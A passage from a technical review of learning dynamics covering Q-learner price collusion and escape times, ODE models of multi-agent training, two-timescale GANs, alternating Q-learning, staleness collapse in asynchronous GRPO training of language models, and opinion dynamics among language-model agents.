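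The difficult part of the proof is that prices do not simply fall step by step. Suppose two firms with no costs both charge 1, earn 0.5 each and have a discount factor of 0.9, so each firm's value for this price is 5. If one firm explores a price of 0.2, it wins the whole market and earns 0.2. Its target for that price is 0.2 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.7, although winning the whole market at this price forever would be worth only 0.2/(1 − 0.9) = 2. The target is so high because it includes the value of returning to the collusive price in the next round.

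Because of these inflated values, both firms can later switch to low prices, earn less than expected, and return to higher prices. Xu and Zhao therefore measure progress first by the values of the low prices and then by the prices themselves. A firm abandons its preferred price only after the value of that price has fallen, so each price cycle removes some of the inflation in the values, even if both firms return to the price they started from.

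Xu and Zhao also prove that if the firms update the values of all actions in every round, they reach the Nash equilibrium without exploring. This extends Asker and colleagues' result to the whole class of games.

### Why it takes so long

The proof relies on a favourable sequence of events in which only one player explores. In an ordinary run both do, and every visit to an unprofitable low price can inflate its value again. Xu and Zhao approximate the result by a random walk with L steps between the starting point and the Nash state. After each exploration, the learners move one step forward with probability p, one step back with probability q, or stay where they are. They cannot move back beyond the starting point. If p and q differ, the expected number of moves needed is

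H = L/(p − q) + [q/(p − q)²] · [(q/p)^L − 1]

With length L = 20, forward probability p = 0.3 and backward probability q = 0.2, the walk takes about 180 moves. Swapping the two probabilities raises this to about 99,500. If the length is doubled to 40, the walk takes about 380 moves with the original probabilities and about 330 million with the swapped ones. The number of moves grows roughly in proportion to the length when forward moves are more likely, and exponentially when backward moves are more likely.

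To test the theory, Xu and Zhao simulated two firms with 100 possible prices and an exploration rate (ε) of 10⁻¹⁰. At this rate, almost nothing random happens between explorations, so their program calculates the outcome of each interval directly instead of running every round. They ran each setting 100 times and measured time in units of 1/ε, the average wait between one firm's explorations. When both firms explored all prices at random, the average time to reach the Nash equilibrium ranged from 260 units to 6.1 billion, and 7% of the settings exceeded the computing limit. Even the shortest average, 260 units, would be 26 million rounds at an exploration rate of 0.00001.

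The random walk reproduces these times closely. In the fitted model, L depends on α(1 − γ), the speed at which a repeated action's value approaches its long-run level. The two probabilities depend on αγ, which controls how strongly exploration inflates values. At a learning rate of 0.1, the fitted relationships give roughly the following:

| Discount factor | Length L | Forward probability | Backward probability | Expected time, in units of 1/ε |
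|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13 | 0.054 | 0.061 | 2,700 |
| 0.7 | 28 | 0.061 | 0.074 | 77,000 |
| 0.8 | 52 | 0.065 | 0.080 | 19 million |
| 0.9 | 155 | 0.068 | 0.086 | about 10¹⁸ |

A higher discount factor lengthens the walk to the Nash state and biases it more strongly away from that state, so the time to reach it grows faster than exponentially. At a discount factor of 0.9, a simulation could run for years without leaving the collusive outcome, even though that outcome is temporary.

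The learning rate has a less regular effect. At a discount factor of 0.75, the same relationships give about 600,000 units at a rate of 0.1, 9 million at 0.06, 200,000 at 0.02 and 300,000 at 0.01. Lowering the rate always lengthens the walk, but below about 0.03, forward moves become more likely than backward ones, which removes the exponential growth.

Preventing just one firm from exploring unprofitable prices has the same effect. In simulations with this restriction, the average time never exceeded 140,000 units. The learners then move towards the Nash state on average, much as in slow drift. When backward moves are more likely than forward ones, the learners reach it only through noise-driven escape, an unusual run of forward moves.

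### The dispute over price cycles

Banchio and Mantegazza attribute cooperation to a resting point where both actions have equal values and the agents keep switching between them together. Xu and Zhao regard this switching as a visible symptom and think collusion lasts because exploration keeps inflating the values of unprofitable actions.

Xu and Zhao tested Banchio and Mantegazza's ODE in the shared-pool version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, where a higher growth factor g makes defection less advantageous. The ODE predicts more cooperation when agents explore less, but cutting the exploration rate from 0.1 to 0.00001 made cooperation rarer for g up to 1.6. The ODE also predicts that the discount factor does not affect the cooperation rate, but cutting that factor from 0.99 to 0.01 made cooperation much rarer over the same range of g.

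A smaller learning rate should make the learners follow the ODE more closely. When Xu and Zhao lowered it from 0.05 to 0.005, at an exploration rate of 0.00001, cooperation became harder to sustain and appeared only when g was about 1.8 or more. They conclude that the ODE misrepresents learners with finite steps.

This last test is weaker than it looks because the ODE averages over exploratory moves, so it applies only if the agents explore many times before their values change much. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a learning rate of 0.005, a repeated action's value gets most of the way to its long-run level in about 20,000 rounds. An agent explores only once in 100,000 rounds, so its values settle between explorations. To approach the limit that Banchio and Mantegazza studied, the learning rate would have to be far below the exploration rate, but here it is 500 times the exploration rate.

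The disagreement is partly about the order of limits. Banchio and Mantegazza hold exploration fixed and shrink the learning rate, while Xu and Zhao hold the learning rate fixed and make exploration rare. The cooperative resting point can therefore exist in the first limit even if collusion is temporary in the second.

The result on the discount factor is a more serious problem for the ODE, because Xu and Zhao obtained it at an exploration rate of 0.1, where the ODE had fitted the original simulations well. Large learning steps may still explain the result. At a discount factor of 0.01, values adjust about a hundred times as fast as at 0.99, so a few rounds of mutual defection can remove the high values that bring the agents back to cooperation. Repeating the experiment with a much smaller learning rate at the same exploration rate would test this.

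Xu and Zhao also object to the assumption that learners start with equal values. Once real learners drift far enough apart to reach mutual defection, they rarely leave it.

### Agents that remember the last round

If agents remember the last round, cooperation can be an equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma, so learners may return to it even if noise repeatedly drives them out. In *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, Meylahn and Schäfer (2026) therefore measure the share of time agents spend cooperating.

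Each agent sees what both players did in the last round, which gives it four situations and 16 possible strategies. Three of these strategies can form an equilibrium when both agents use the same one: always defecting, Win-Stay-Lose-Shift, and Grim Trigger, which cooperates only after mutual cooperation. Meylahn and Schäfer keep the learning and exploration rates constant, so the agents never settle permanently. They prove that for small enough learning rates, the agents keep returning to every pair of strategies in which each is a best response to some strategy. At a discount factor of 0.8, however, the proof requires a learning rate below about 0.00003, so it doesn't cover the main simulations, which use rates from 0.1 to 0.2.

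The paper predicts which equilibrium dominates by comparing how large an error in the action values would be needed to leave each one. For each equilibrium, it uses the smallest difference between the values of the two actions across all four situations. These values are calculated from average rewards, so the comparison does not include the size of the noise.

Let R be the payoff for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, T for defecting alone and S for cooperating alone. When exploration is rare, the smallest difference for constant defection is P − S, apart from a factor common to both equilibria. For Win-Stay, Lose-Shift it is γ(R − P) − (T − R), because an agent that defects once gains T − R now and loses R − P in the next round, when both agents defect. With an exploration rate ε, the two differences are equal at a discount factor of

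γ = 2(T + P − R − S) / {(1 − ε)[2(R − P) + ε(P + S − R − T)]}

Cooperative strategies are predicted to dominate above this boundary. For T = 1, S = 0, P = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, the boundary is 0.85 when R is 0.7 and 0.54 when R is 0.8.

Meylahn and Schäfer tested the boundary on 13,680 combinations of settings, with ten starting points each and runs of 200 million rounds. They scored its predictions by macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two outcomes. An F1 score penalises both false predictions and missed cases. A perfect predictor has a macro F1 of 1, and one that always gives the same answer scores at most 0.5. The boundary scored between 0.85 and 0.95 in the main comparisons.

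The method predicts the end of defection better than the start of full cooperation. It scored about 0.95 when predicting whether mutual defection filled at least half of the rounds, but only 0.6 to 0.7 when predicting the same for mutual cooperation. Near the boundary, the agents often choose different actions, so neither mutual defection nor mutual cooperation dominates. The Grim Trigger strategy hardly ever appeared.

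This success is possible even though average dynamics cannot give escape times, because predicting which equilibrium dominates requires only knowing which one takes longer to leave. Escape times depend exponentially on the barriers, so even a modest difference in height can make one equilibrium dominate. In the example with states A and B, the exponent for B is 20% larger, and at a learning rate of 0.05 the learners spend 88% of their time there. Errors in the estimated barriers therefore matter mostly near the boundary, where the barriers are similar in height.

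The shortcut also assumes that the noise is similar in both equilibria. Meylahn and Schäfer justify this by the shared exploration rate, but acknowledge that the values can fluctuate differently. The assumption can fail, as in the modified Stag Hunt, where the state with the lower barrier is harder to leave. The high scores are therefore evidence about the game and settings tested, and the same comparison could give the wrong answer elsewhere.

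Long waits also limit what the simulations can show. At learning and exploration rates well below 0.1, the share of time agents spent in each strategy often still depended on the starting values after 200 million rounds. When both rates were 0.025, the score fell to 0.82. At a discount factor of 0.85, some runs kept switching between long phases of different strategies, so even similar averages could be misleading.

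### Why the studies reach different answers

The largest difference between these results comes from whether agents can remember the previous round. Xu and Zhao's agents cannot react to it, so their result does not conflict with lasting cooperation under Win-Stay, Lose-Shift, a strategy that depends on the previous round's outcome. In the Stag Hunt, cooperation is an equilibrium even without memory.

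How long cooperation lasts also depends on the exploration rule. Under epsilon-greedy exploration, an agent tries an action that looks bad as often as one that looks only slightly worse than the best. A Boltzmann agent may almost never try defection if defection's estimated value has fallen far enough, so Xu and Zhao exclude Boltzmann exploration from their theorem. Dolgopolov (2024), in *Reinforcement learning in a prisoner's dilemma*, derives a formula in which the learning rate and the payoffs determine whether players cooperate or defect as they stop experimenting. According to Xu and Zhao, Dolgopolov's results include cases where mutual cooperation is stochastically stable under Boltzmann exploration.

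The apparent outcome of a short simulation can depend on when it ends. *Learned Collusion* (2023) reports that Q-learners in a Prisoner's Dilemma left mutual defection fairly often within 10,000 rounds, but that joint cooperation did not last. Their estimated values for both actions stayed high and close together for a while, then fell until the learners were stuck in defection again.

### Telling slow drift from noise-driven escape

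The agents' actions alone may not be enough to distinguish a stable state from slow drift, because both produce a long quiet phase followed by a sudden change. Comparing the Q-values with their current targets helps. In a stable state, the Q-values fluctuate around their targets, whereas during slow drift at least one stays far above or far below its target.

A more direct test is to save the Q-values during the quiet phase and solve the mean ODE from those values, with the correct update frequencies. If the solution also leaves the quiet phase, drift is enough to explain the change. If it stays, the cause must be noise or the finite step size, and running the deterministic map from the same values shows whether the step size alone is enough.

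When the equations are unknown, the observer can restart many copies of the learners from the saved values with different random numbers to help tell noise-driven escape from drift. The chance of noise-driven escape doesn't depend on how long the learners have already waited, so the standard deviation of the exit times is about equal to their mean, and about 5% of runs last more than three times the mean. Exit times under drift are more regular. For the long cooperative phase that Goll and colleagues found, treating the waits between one agent's defections as random gives a standard deviation of only about 30% of the mean.

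Changing the learning rate distinguishes drift from escape even more clearly. Halving it roughly doubles the number of rounds that drift takes but squares the escape time, apart from constant factors. The copies should have the same level of exploration and the same starting values, because changing either can alter the barrier.

Larger batches make escape exponentially slower, but they speed up drift per update, because each batch is more likely to contain the rare action whose value is out of date.

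## Evidence from training neural networks and language models

The Q-learners in the Prisoner's Dilemma are small enough that researchers can calculate the eigenvalues of their mean ODE exactly. This is usually impractical for neural networks, which have thousands to billions of parameters, so most researchers instead train networks at several settings and compare the results. These experiments can show that update rates matter, but few test an ODE's predictions.

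### Adversarial networks with two learning rates

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of networks trained against each other. The generator produces artificial images, and the discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. Each network's task changes as the other learns, as it does for independent learners, but one designer controls both networks and can choose how fast each learns.

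In *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017), Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues gave the generator and discriminator different learning rates. They justified this with Borkar's two-timescale theorem, treating the discriminator as the fast learner. To measure image quality, they introduced the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the mean and covariance of features that an image-recognition network extracts from real and generated images. Lower scores are better.

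They ran each image experiment eight times, with learning rates as large as they could make them without losing stability. DCGAN and WGAN-GP are two GAN designs, and the other names in the table are image collections. Their best scores included:

| Design and images | Discriminator rate | Generator rate | FID with two rates | FID with one rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCGAN, CelebA | 0.00001 | 0.0005 | 12.5 | 21.4 |
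| DCGAN, CIFAR-10 | 0.0001 | 0.0005 | 36.9 | 37.7 |
| DCGAN, LSUN | 0.00001 | 0.0001 | 57.5 | 70.4 |
| WGAN-GP, CIFAR-10 | 0.0003 | 0.0001 | 24.8 | 29.3 |
| WGAN-GP, LSUN | 0.0003 | 0.0001 | 9.5 | 20.5 |

Two rates gave better scores in every comparison. With one rate, all DCGAN runs on CelebA and LSUN diverged.

The scores are weaker evidence for the theorem than for the method. In the DCGAN runs, the generator's learning rate was 5 to 50 times the discriminator's, although the theory normally treats the generator as the slow learner. Heusel and colleagues correctly note that learning rates do not show how strongly each network disturbs the other, but this means almost any pair of rates that works could count as support for the theorem. The WGAN-GP comparison also changed the number of discriminator updates. On images, the original method updates the discriminator five times for each generator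 update, while the version with two rates updates it once.

Their toy example shows that two learners with very different learning rates can be equally fast. One learner changes x to lower (1 + x²)(100 − y²), and the other changes y to raise it, so both should settle at zero. They converged faster with rates of 0.0001 for x and 0.01 for y than when both used 0.01 or both used 0.001. Near zero, the pull on x is 100 times as strong as the pull on y, so at these rates each learner closes 2% of its distance to zero per step. Using 0.01 for both fails because that rate is exactly at the stability limit for x, which then jumps to the opposite side of zero without getting any closer.

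### Changing only the ratio

In *Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria*, Fiez and Ratliff (2020) followed their theorem on finite timescale ratios with simulations. In one game with two parameters per player, the ODE predicts that the equilibrium is stable only if the ascending learner is more than twice as fast as the descending one. The simulated learners circled when it was exactly twice as fast and converged when it was 2.5, 3, 5 or 10 times as fast.

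In a second game, a resting point that is not an equilibrium is stable as long as the ascending learner is less than twice as fast as the other. Learners settled there at a speed ratio of 0.75, but at 5 and 12 they moved to a nearby Nash equilibrium. In a third game, the ratio determined which of several equilibria the learners reached from the same starting point. All these learners took tiny steps without noise, so they should follow the ODE closely. The simulations confirm the calculations but do not show whether large networks behave the same way.

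The Dirac-GAN, a toy model that Mescheder and colleagues proposed in 2018, is a step closer to real networks. Its generator has one parameter θ and always outputs the number θ, while the real data are always 0. The discriminator multiplies its input by ω and pays a penalty of strength μ for a large ω. If the discriminator learns τ times as fast, the equations near equilibrium are

dθ/dt = −ω/2

dω/dt = τ(θ/2 − μω)

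This system is stable for every positive τ and μ, so the ratio affects only how quickly it settles. For μ = 0.3, the slowest disturbance decays at a rate of 0.15 when τ = 1, 0.6 when τ = 4, 1.2 when τ = 8 and 1.07 when τ = 16. Learners in the simulations also converged faster at a ratio of 8 than at 16, even though they still oscillated slightly at 8.

Fiez and Ratliff then trained GANs on images, keeping the generator's learning rate the same and changing only the discriminator's. They trained each version three times and scored a moving average of the generator's weights. With the weaker of two penalties, the average FID scores after 300,000 updates were:

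| Discriminator rate divided by generator rate | CIFAR-10 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.40 | 5.72 |
| 2 | 18.50 | 5.00 |
| 4 | 17.72 | 4.95 |
| 8 | 18.45 | 5.21 |

In the image experiments, as in the Dirac-GAN, a faster discriminator helps up to a point and then hurts. Fiez and Ratliff suggest that some insights from simple models may therefore carry over to deep networks. The Dirac-GAN's numbers do not carry over, however. Its best ratio is 1/μ², so a penalty ten times as strong should lower that ratio by a factor of 100. In the image experiments, the same change left the best ratio at 4 on CIFAR-10 and at 2 or 4 on CelebA.

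These runs also do not test a stability threshold, because Fiez and Ratliff's theory predicts stability at every ratio under their assumptions about penalised GANs. The scores measure image quality after a certain number of updates, so they reflect how quickly training improves the images.

### Agents that take turns

When one player minimises xy and the other maximises it, x and y stay bounded if the players take turns updating. Su, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tried much longer turns with deep networks in *Multi-Agent Alternate Q-Learning*. In their method, MA2QL, one agent updates its Q-values many times while the others keep their policies fixed, and then the next agent starts updating. All agents act in the environment throughout.

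The guarantee applies to teams that share one reward. During a turn, the learning agent faces fixed teammates, so its update is a contraction and its values approach the correct ones. Any change it then makes to its policy raises the whole team's reward or leaves it the same. Su and colleagues prove that the joint policy converges to a Nash equilibrium, though not necessarily the best one for the team, if every agent gets close enough to the correct values in each turn and always has a single best action.

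The argument fails when agents have opposing interests. In Matching Pennies, two players who take turns choosing their best reply cycle through the four combinations of heads and tails forever, because each improvement for one player is a loss for the other.

To make the comparison with simultaneous independent Q-learning fair, Su and colleagues gave both methods the same number of environment steps and each agent the same total number of updates. With three agents, for example, an agent makes three times as many updates per step during its turn and none during the others' turns. They used five random seeds for each result.

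The first test was a random game with 30 states and three agents, small enough for tables of Q-values. Simultaneous learners took about 2,000 steps to converge, while MA2QL took fewer than 100 and reached a higher reward, close to the best possible. With a discount factor of 0.9, rewards of at most 1 and a permitted error of 0.1, the theory requires 73 sweeps through the table per turn, but a single sweep per turn was enough in a version that used exact calculations instead of samples.

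The tests with neural networks covered three groups of tasks:

- In three tasks with simulated particles, five or seven agents had to arrange themselves in a pattern.
- In three robot tasks, each agent controlled some of the joints of a simulated body, such as a hopping leg.
- In three battles from the video game StarCraft, each agent controlled one unit.

MA2QL ended with better results than simultaneous learning in all but the easiest StarCraft battle, where both methods won every time. In two of the particle tasks, simultaneous learners improved faster at first, and in two their rewards sometimes fell late in training. MA2QL's advantage was large in the robot tasks, where one agent's movements strongly affect what the others experience.

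The order in which agents took turns mattered little if it stayed the same from round to round. A random order in each round gave worse results, though still better than simultaneous learning. Su and colleagues suggest that random order leaves some agents with fewer updates. In the hopping task, turns of 4,000 updates left the agents with a mediocre policy, while turns of 8,000 and 40,000 both led to a good one.

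The value of long turns suggests that MA2QL works mainly by separating timescales. It may also help by keeping data fresher. The networks learn from a replay buffer, a store of past experience, which includes rounds from before the other agents last changed their policies. Su and colleagues bound the resulting error in the learning target by

(2 − γ)/(1 − γ) × (largest reward) × D

where γ is the discount factor and D measures how far the other agents' current policies differ from the average policies behind the stored data. At γ = 0.99 the first factor is 101, so even a difference of 1% allows an error as large as the largest reward. When only one agent learns at a time, the others' policies stay closer to those in the buffer. But the old data also mean that the convergence guarantee covers tables only, as Su and colleagues acknowledge.

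### Language models that learn from outdated answers

In reinforcement learning for language models, outdated data are a side effect of saving time, whereas replay buffers reuse old data on purpose. The model answers prompts, a checker scores the answers, and an update makes the better answers more likely. Some answers take far longer to write than others, and in synchronous training every machine waits for the slowest one before the model updates. Asynchronous training lets some machines write answers continuously while others update the model, so some answers come from an older version of it. An answer's staleness is the number of updates between the version that wrote it and the version that trains on it.

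Much of the research uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each prompt, the model writes a group of answers, and GRPO scores each answer by how many standard deviations its reward is above or below the group's average. To correct for outdated data, GRPO weights each token by the ratio of its probability under the current model to its probability under the version that wrote it. It also limits how much large changes in this ratio can affect an update. The correction is incomplete because the model still learns from answers that its current version might rarely write.

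Xu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *GAC*, trained the 1.7-billion-parameter model Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics problems and varied only the staleness. Synchronous training converged. With a staleness of 8 updates, training looked stable until about update 220, when reward and accuracy collapsed and did not recover. The collapse came at about update 150 with a staleness of 16, and at about update 130 with a staleness of 32.

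Xu and colleagues found that consecutive gradients became aligned before each collapse. They measured the cosine of the angle between them, which is near zero when their directions are unrelated. The cosine stayed near zero in synchronous training, but its absolute value jumped around update 180 at a staleness of 8 and rose as early as update 80 at a staleness of 16. Their method, GAC, shrinks the part of a gradient that repeats the previous one and skips the update if the overlap is too large. They report that this keeps training stable even when the data are very stale, which supports their view that the alignment helps cause the collapse.

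Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, varied the learning rate η as well. The machines that write answers receive the latest weights every S updates, so staleness rises from 0 to S − 1 and then returns to 0. In experiments with versions of Llama 3.2 with one and three billion parameters, two patterns emerged:

- The largest stable learning rate is roughly proportional to 1/S. Doubling the interval between synchronisations means halving the learning rate.
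- In runs that do collapse, the number of updates before collapse is roughly proportional to 1/η and depends little on S.

Experiments with a larger model, Qwen3-8B, at an interval of 16 supported the second pattern, though the total amount of learning before collapse differed.

The first pattern fits ODE theory well. At learning rate η, a delay of k updates lasts kη units of ODE time. If k is fixed and η goes to zero, the delay vanishes, which is why the mean ODE is the same for every S. At practical learning rates, the delay can matter, and kη measures how much.

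Song and colleagues explain both patterns with a feedback model. Let s, between 0 and 1, measure how consistently updates point in the same direction. Outdated data can reinforce the latest movement, and one version of the model gives the consistency in the next cycle as

s ← gs / √(1 + g²s²)

where g is proportional to the average staleness times the learning rate. If g is below 1, s shrinks to zero. If g is 1.1, s settles at 0.42, and if g is 2, at 0.87. The language model then drifts steadily away from its starting point. Their optimiser, AdamW, adjusts each parameter's step to the typical size of its gradient, which limits the speed of the drift. Collapse comes after a certain distance, so halving the learning rate doubles the number of updates it takes.

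Slow drift behaves this way, unlike noise-driven escape. The finding also means that a long period of improvement is poor evidence of stability, since a lower learning rate may only postpone the collapse. Song and colleagues count a run as stable if it does not collapse before training ends, so some of their stable runs might have collapsed if training had continued.

Their model is still an interpretation, because it rests on the assumption that outdated data reinforce movement in a lasting direction, and the position of the stability boundary comes from the experiments. Xu and colleagues report collapse times that depend on staleness, which seems to conflict with the second pattern, but the effect shrinks as staleness grows. Raising staleness from 8 to 16 brought the collapse forward by 70 updates, and raising it from 16 to 32 by only 20, as expected if the drift approaches a maximum speed.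 The two groups disagree more about warning signs. Song and colleagues caution that gradients can look unrelated while the optimiser's steps already point in a consistent direction, so a cosine near zero does not guarantee stability.

Other experiments help show how much staleness is too much. *Stale but Stable* (2026) compares two runs that differ only in whether the data are 1 or 8 updates old, and only the run with older data collapses. *DORA* (2026) describes a training system that limits staleness to 3 updates and reports almost no loss of quality. In that system, fresh answers were correct 58.9% of the time and answers one update old 55.6%, but the older answers were also typically 47% longer, and the difference in accuracy disappeared among problems of similar difficulty.

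This is good evidence that slightly old answers are no worse in quality. It doesn't establish that learning from them is safe, because the records cover only updates 20 to 100, and the run with a staleness of 8 that Xu and colleagues describe also looked healthy at that stage.

*Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) points out that a cap on unfinished work does not strictly limit the age of each answer. A single slow answer can fall many updates behind while the queue stays short.

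### From one language model to several

The experiments on staleness show that outdated data can ruin training, but each trains a single language model. None of them tests whether an ODE correctly predicts the stability of training when several language models learn from one another.

A small calculation suggests why the results might differ. Let two learners follow

dx/dt = −x − 2y

dy/dt = 2x − y

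The eigenvalues are −1 ± 2i, so the system is stable. Suppose each learner uses its own current value but the other's value from d units of ODE time ago. The oscillations start to grow when d exceeds π/(6√3), or about 0.30. This is a staleness of about 30 updates at a learning rate of 0.01, and about 300 updates at 0.001. As in the experiments of Song and colleagues, the limit depends on staleness times learning rate, although the cause here is a late response to an opponent.

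Learners that push each other in the same direction can tolerate much older information about each other than competing learners can. If they follow dx/dt = −x + cy and dy/dt = cx − y, with c between −1 and 1, the system is stable however old that information is. Teams of models may therefore stay stable at a level of staleness that would make competing models oscillate. This is only a linear example, but one could test the prediction by training some pairs of models with shared rewards and others with opposed rewards, all at the same staleness.

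### Language-model agents that exchange answers

*Physics of Agents* (El, Paeng and colleagues, 2026) compares an ODE with groups of language models that influence one another. The language models' weights stayed fixed during the experiment, and only their answers changed. The results are about discussion rather than training, but they bear directly on how an ODE model should treat update rates.

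Each group had 32 agents with different personas or areas of expertise. They answered mathematics questions with two options, or said whether they agreed with political statements. Each agent then read messages from its neighbours in a network and answered again. It tended to agree with some neighbours and disagree with others. In most groups, the agents updated in synchronised rounds.

In a further experiment with the model GPT-4o-mini, each agent updated at random times, on average once every two rounds. El and colleagues describe this with an ODE for each agent's average opinion m, which lies between −1 and 1:

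dm/dt = (1/τ) [ tanh(H) − m ]

Here H combines the agent's own leaning with the influence of its neighbours, and 1/τ is its update rate. For predictions from one round to the next, they turn this into

m ← (1 − ε)m + ε · tanh(H)

where ε is the chance that an agent updates at least once in a round. They estimate ε from the data. Their discrete rule assumes that every agent updates in every round.

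Starting from the agents' first answers, the rules predicted the following percentages of later answers correctly. All the questions were new to the rules, and some of the networks were too:

| Prediction | Political, same networks | Political, new networks | Mathematics, same networks | Mathematics, new networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents keep their first answer | 78.3 | 76.9 | 64.3 | 65.0 |
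| Discrete rule | 66.0 | 62.8 | 54.9 | 54.7 |
| Continuous rule | 80.4 | 78.5 | 65.3 | 65.9 |

The continuous rule is 10 to 16 percentage points better than the discrete one, but only 1 or 2 points better than predicting that nobody will change their mind. The important difference between the two rules is ε. At the update rate in this experiment, an agent has about a 39% chance of updating in any given round, so a rule that updates everyone predicts too many changes. Continuous time is probably not the main reason for the continuous rule's lead over the discrete one, since its predictions also move one round at a time.

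El and colleagues found a similar pattern in the synchronised groups, where the continuous rule usually had higher plain accuracy but lost this advantage when they gave changed and unchanged answers equal weight. They report only plain accuracy for the experiment with separate clocks, so the result supports including update frequencies in a model but is weak evidence that the ODE can predict which agents will change their answers.

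Updating at different times can also change the outcome. Two agents that adopt each other's opinions may never agree if they update at the same time, but they agree at once if one updates first.

### Where large networks depart from the ODE

The assumptions behind the mean ODE are easy to satisfy with a table of Q-values and much harder to satisfy with a large network.

The theorems require very small steps or learning rates that shrink in a particular way. As Fiez and Ratliff point out, Heusel and colleagues relied on a theorem for shrinking rates but kept theirs constant. Fiez and Ratliff did lower their rates, but according to their formula, the rates shrink by the same percentage each time, so their sum is finite, which breaks one of the usual conditions. Constant rates are also common with language models. The ODE then approximates training only for a limited time, and the collapses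 at high staleness show that this time can be short.

Adaptive optimisers such as RMSprop, Adam and AdamW divide each parameter's step by the typical size of its recent gradients. Near a resting point, where noise dominates the gradients, these divisors are nearly constant, so they act like the frequency matrix and can change the point's stability. A critical ratio calculated for plain gradient steps may therefore be wrong for RMSprop, which Fiez and Ratliff used on images. They acknowledge that their theory does not strictly cover RMSprop, but suggest that it still applies if the eigenvalues are real. Real eigenvalues are not enough in general. For example, the system with rows (1, −4) and (2, −6) has eigenvalues of about −0.44 and −4.56, but it becomes unstable if the first learner moves more than six times as fast as the second.

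Adam also averages past gradients, which gives the learner momentum. Heusel and colleagues show that under certain conditions it follows the equation of a heavy ball rolling with friction a. For learners with average update h, this becomes

d²x/dt² + a · dx/dt = h(x)

Training with momentum can be unstable in a game if friction is too low, whereas a ball rolling into a valley comes to rest with any amount of friction. For example, with eigenvalues of −1 ± 2i, the plain ODE is stable, but the version with momentum is stable only if the friction coefficient a is above 2. The conditions are also restrictive, because typical gradient sizes must stay constant and Adam must average over more past gradients as the learning rate falls. Most users keep the number of past gradients it averages over fixed.

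Deep learning also often breaks the assumption that data are fresh. A replay buffer makes the average update depend on past policies as well as the current one, so an accurate equation would also have to describe the buffer's contents. Staleness requires an equation with a delay, unless the learning rate is so small that the delay doesn't matter.

Smoothness depends on the training method. Heusel and colleagues note that their proof excludes networks with ReLU units, a very common type whose output has a sharp bend. Deep Q-learners that always pick the highest-valued action change policy abruptly when a different action becomes the highest-valued, as do epsilon-greedy agents with tables. A language model's token probabilities change smoothly with its weights, but GRPO's limit on the probability ratio introduces abrupt changes in the gradient.

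Shared parameters cause the most basic problem. In a table, each value has its own equation, and its update frequency multiplies only that equation. But if several agents use the same network, their updates add up. If a fraction pᵢ of the data comes from agent i, the mean ODE becomes

dx/dt = Σ pᵢ hᵢ(x)

When agents share parameters, the update frequencies can move the resting point. Suppose one agent's data pull a shared parameter towards 1 and the other's pull it equally strongly towards −1. With equal amounts of data, the parameter settles at 0. If the first agent supplies three quarters of the data, it settles at 0.5. An ODE that assumes equal frequencies would then get the resting point wrong, although finding it is the easiest test of such a model. Su and colleagues avoided this problem by giving each agent its own network, but a designer who trains copies of one language model against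 each other cannot do so. The resting point can also move within a single network, which uses the same weights for many prompts, if some kinds of prompts supply more of the data than others.
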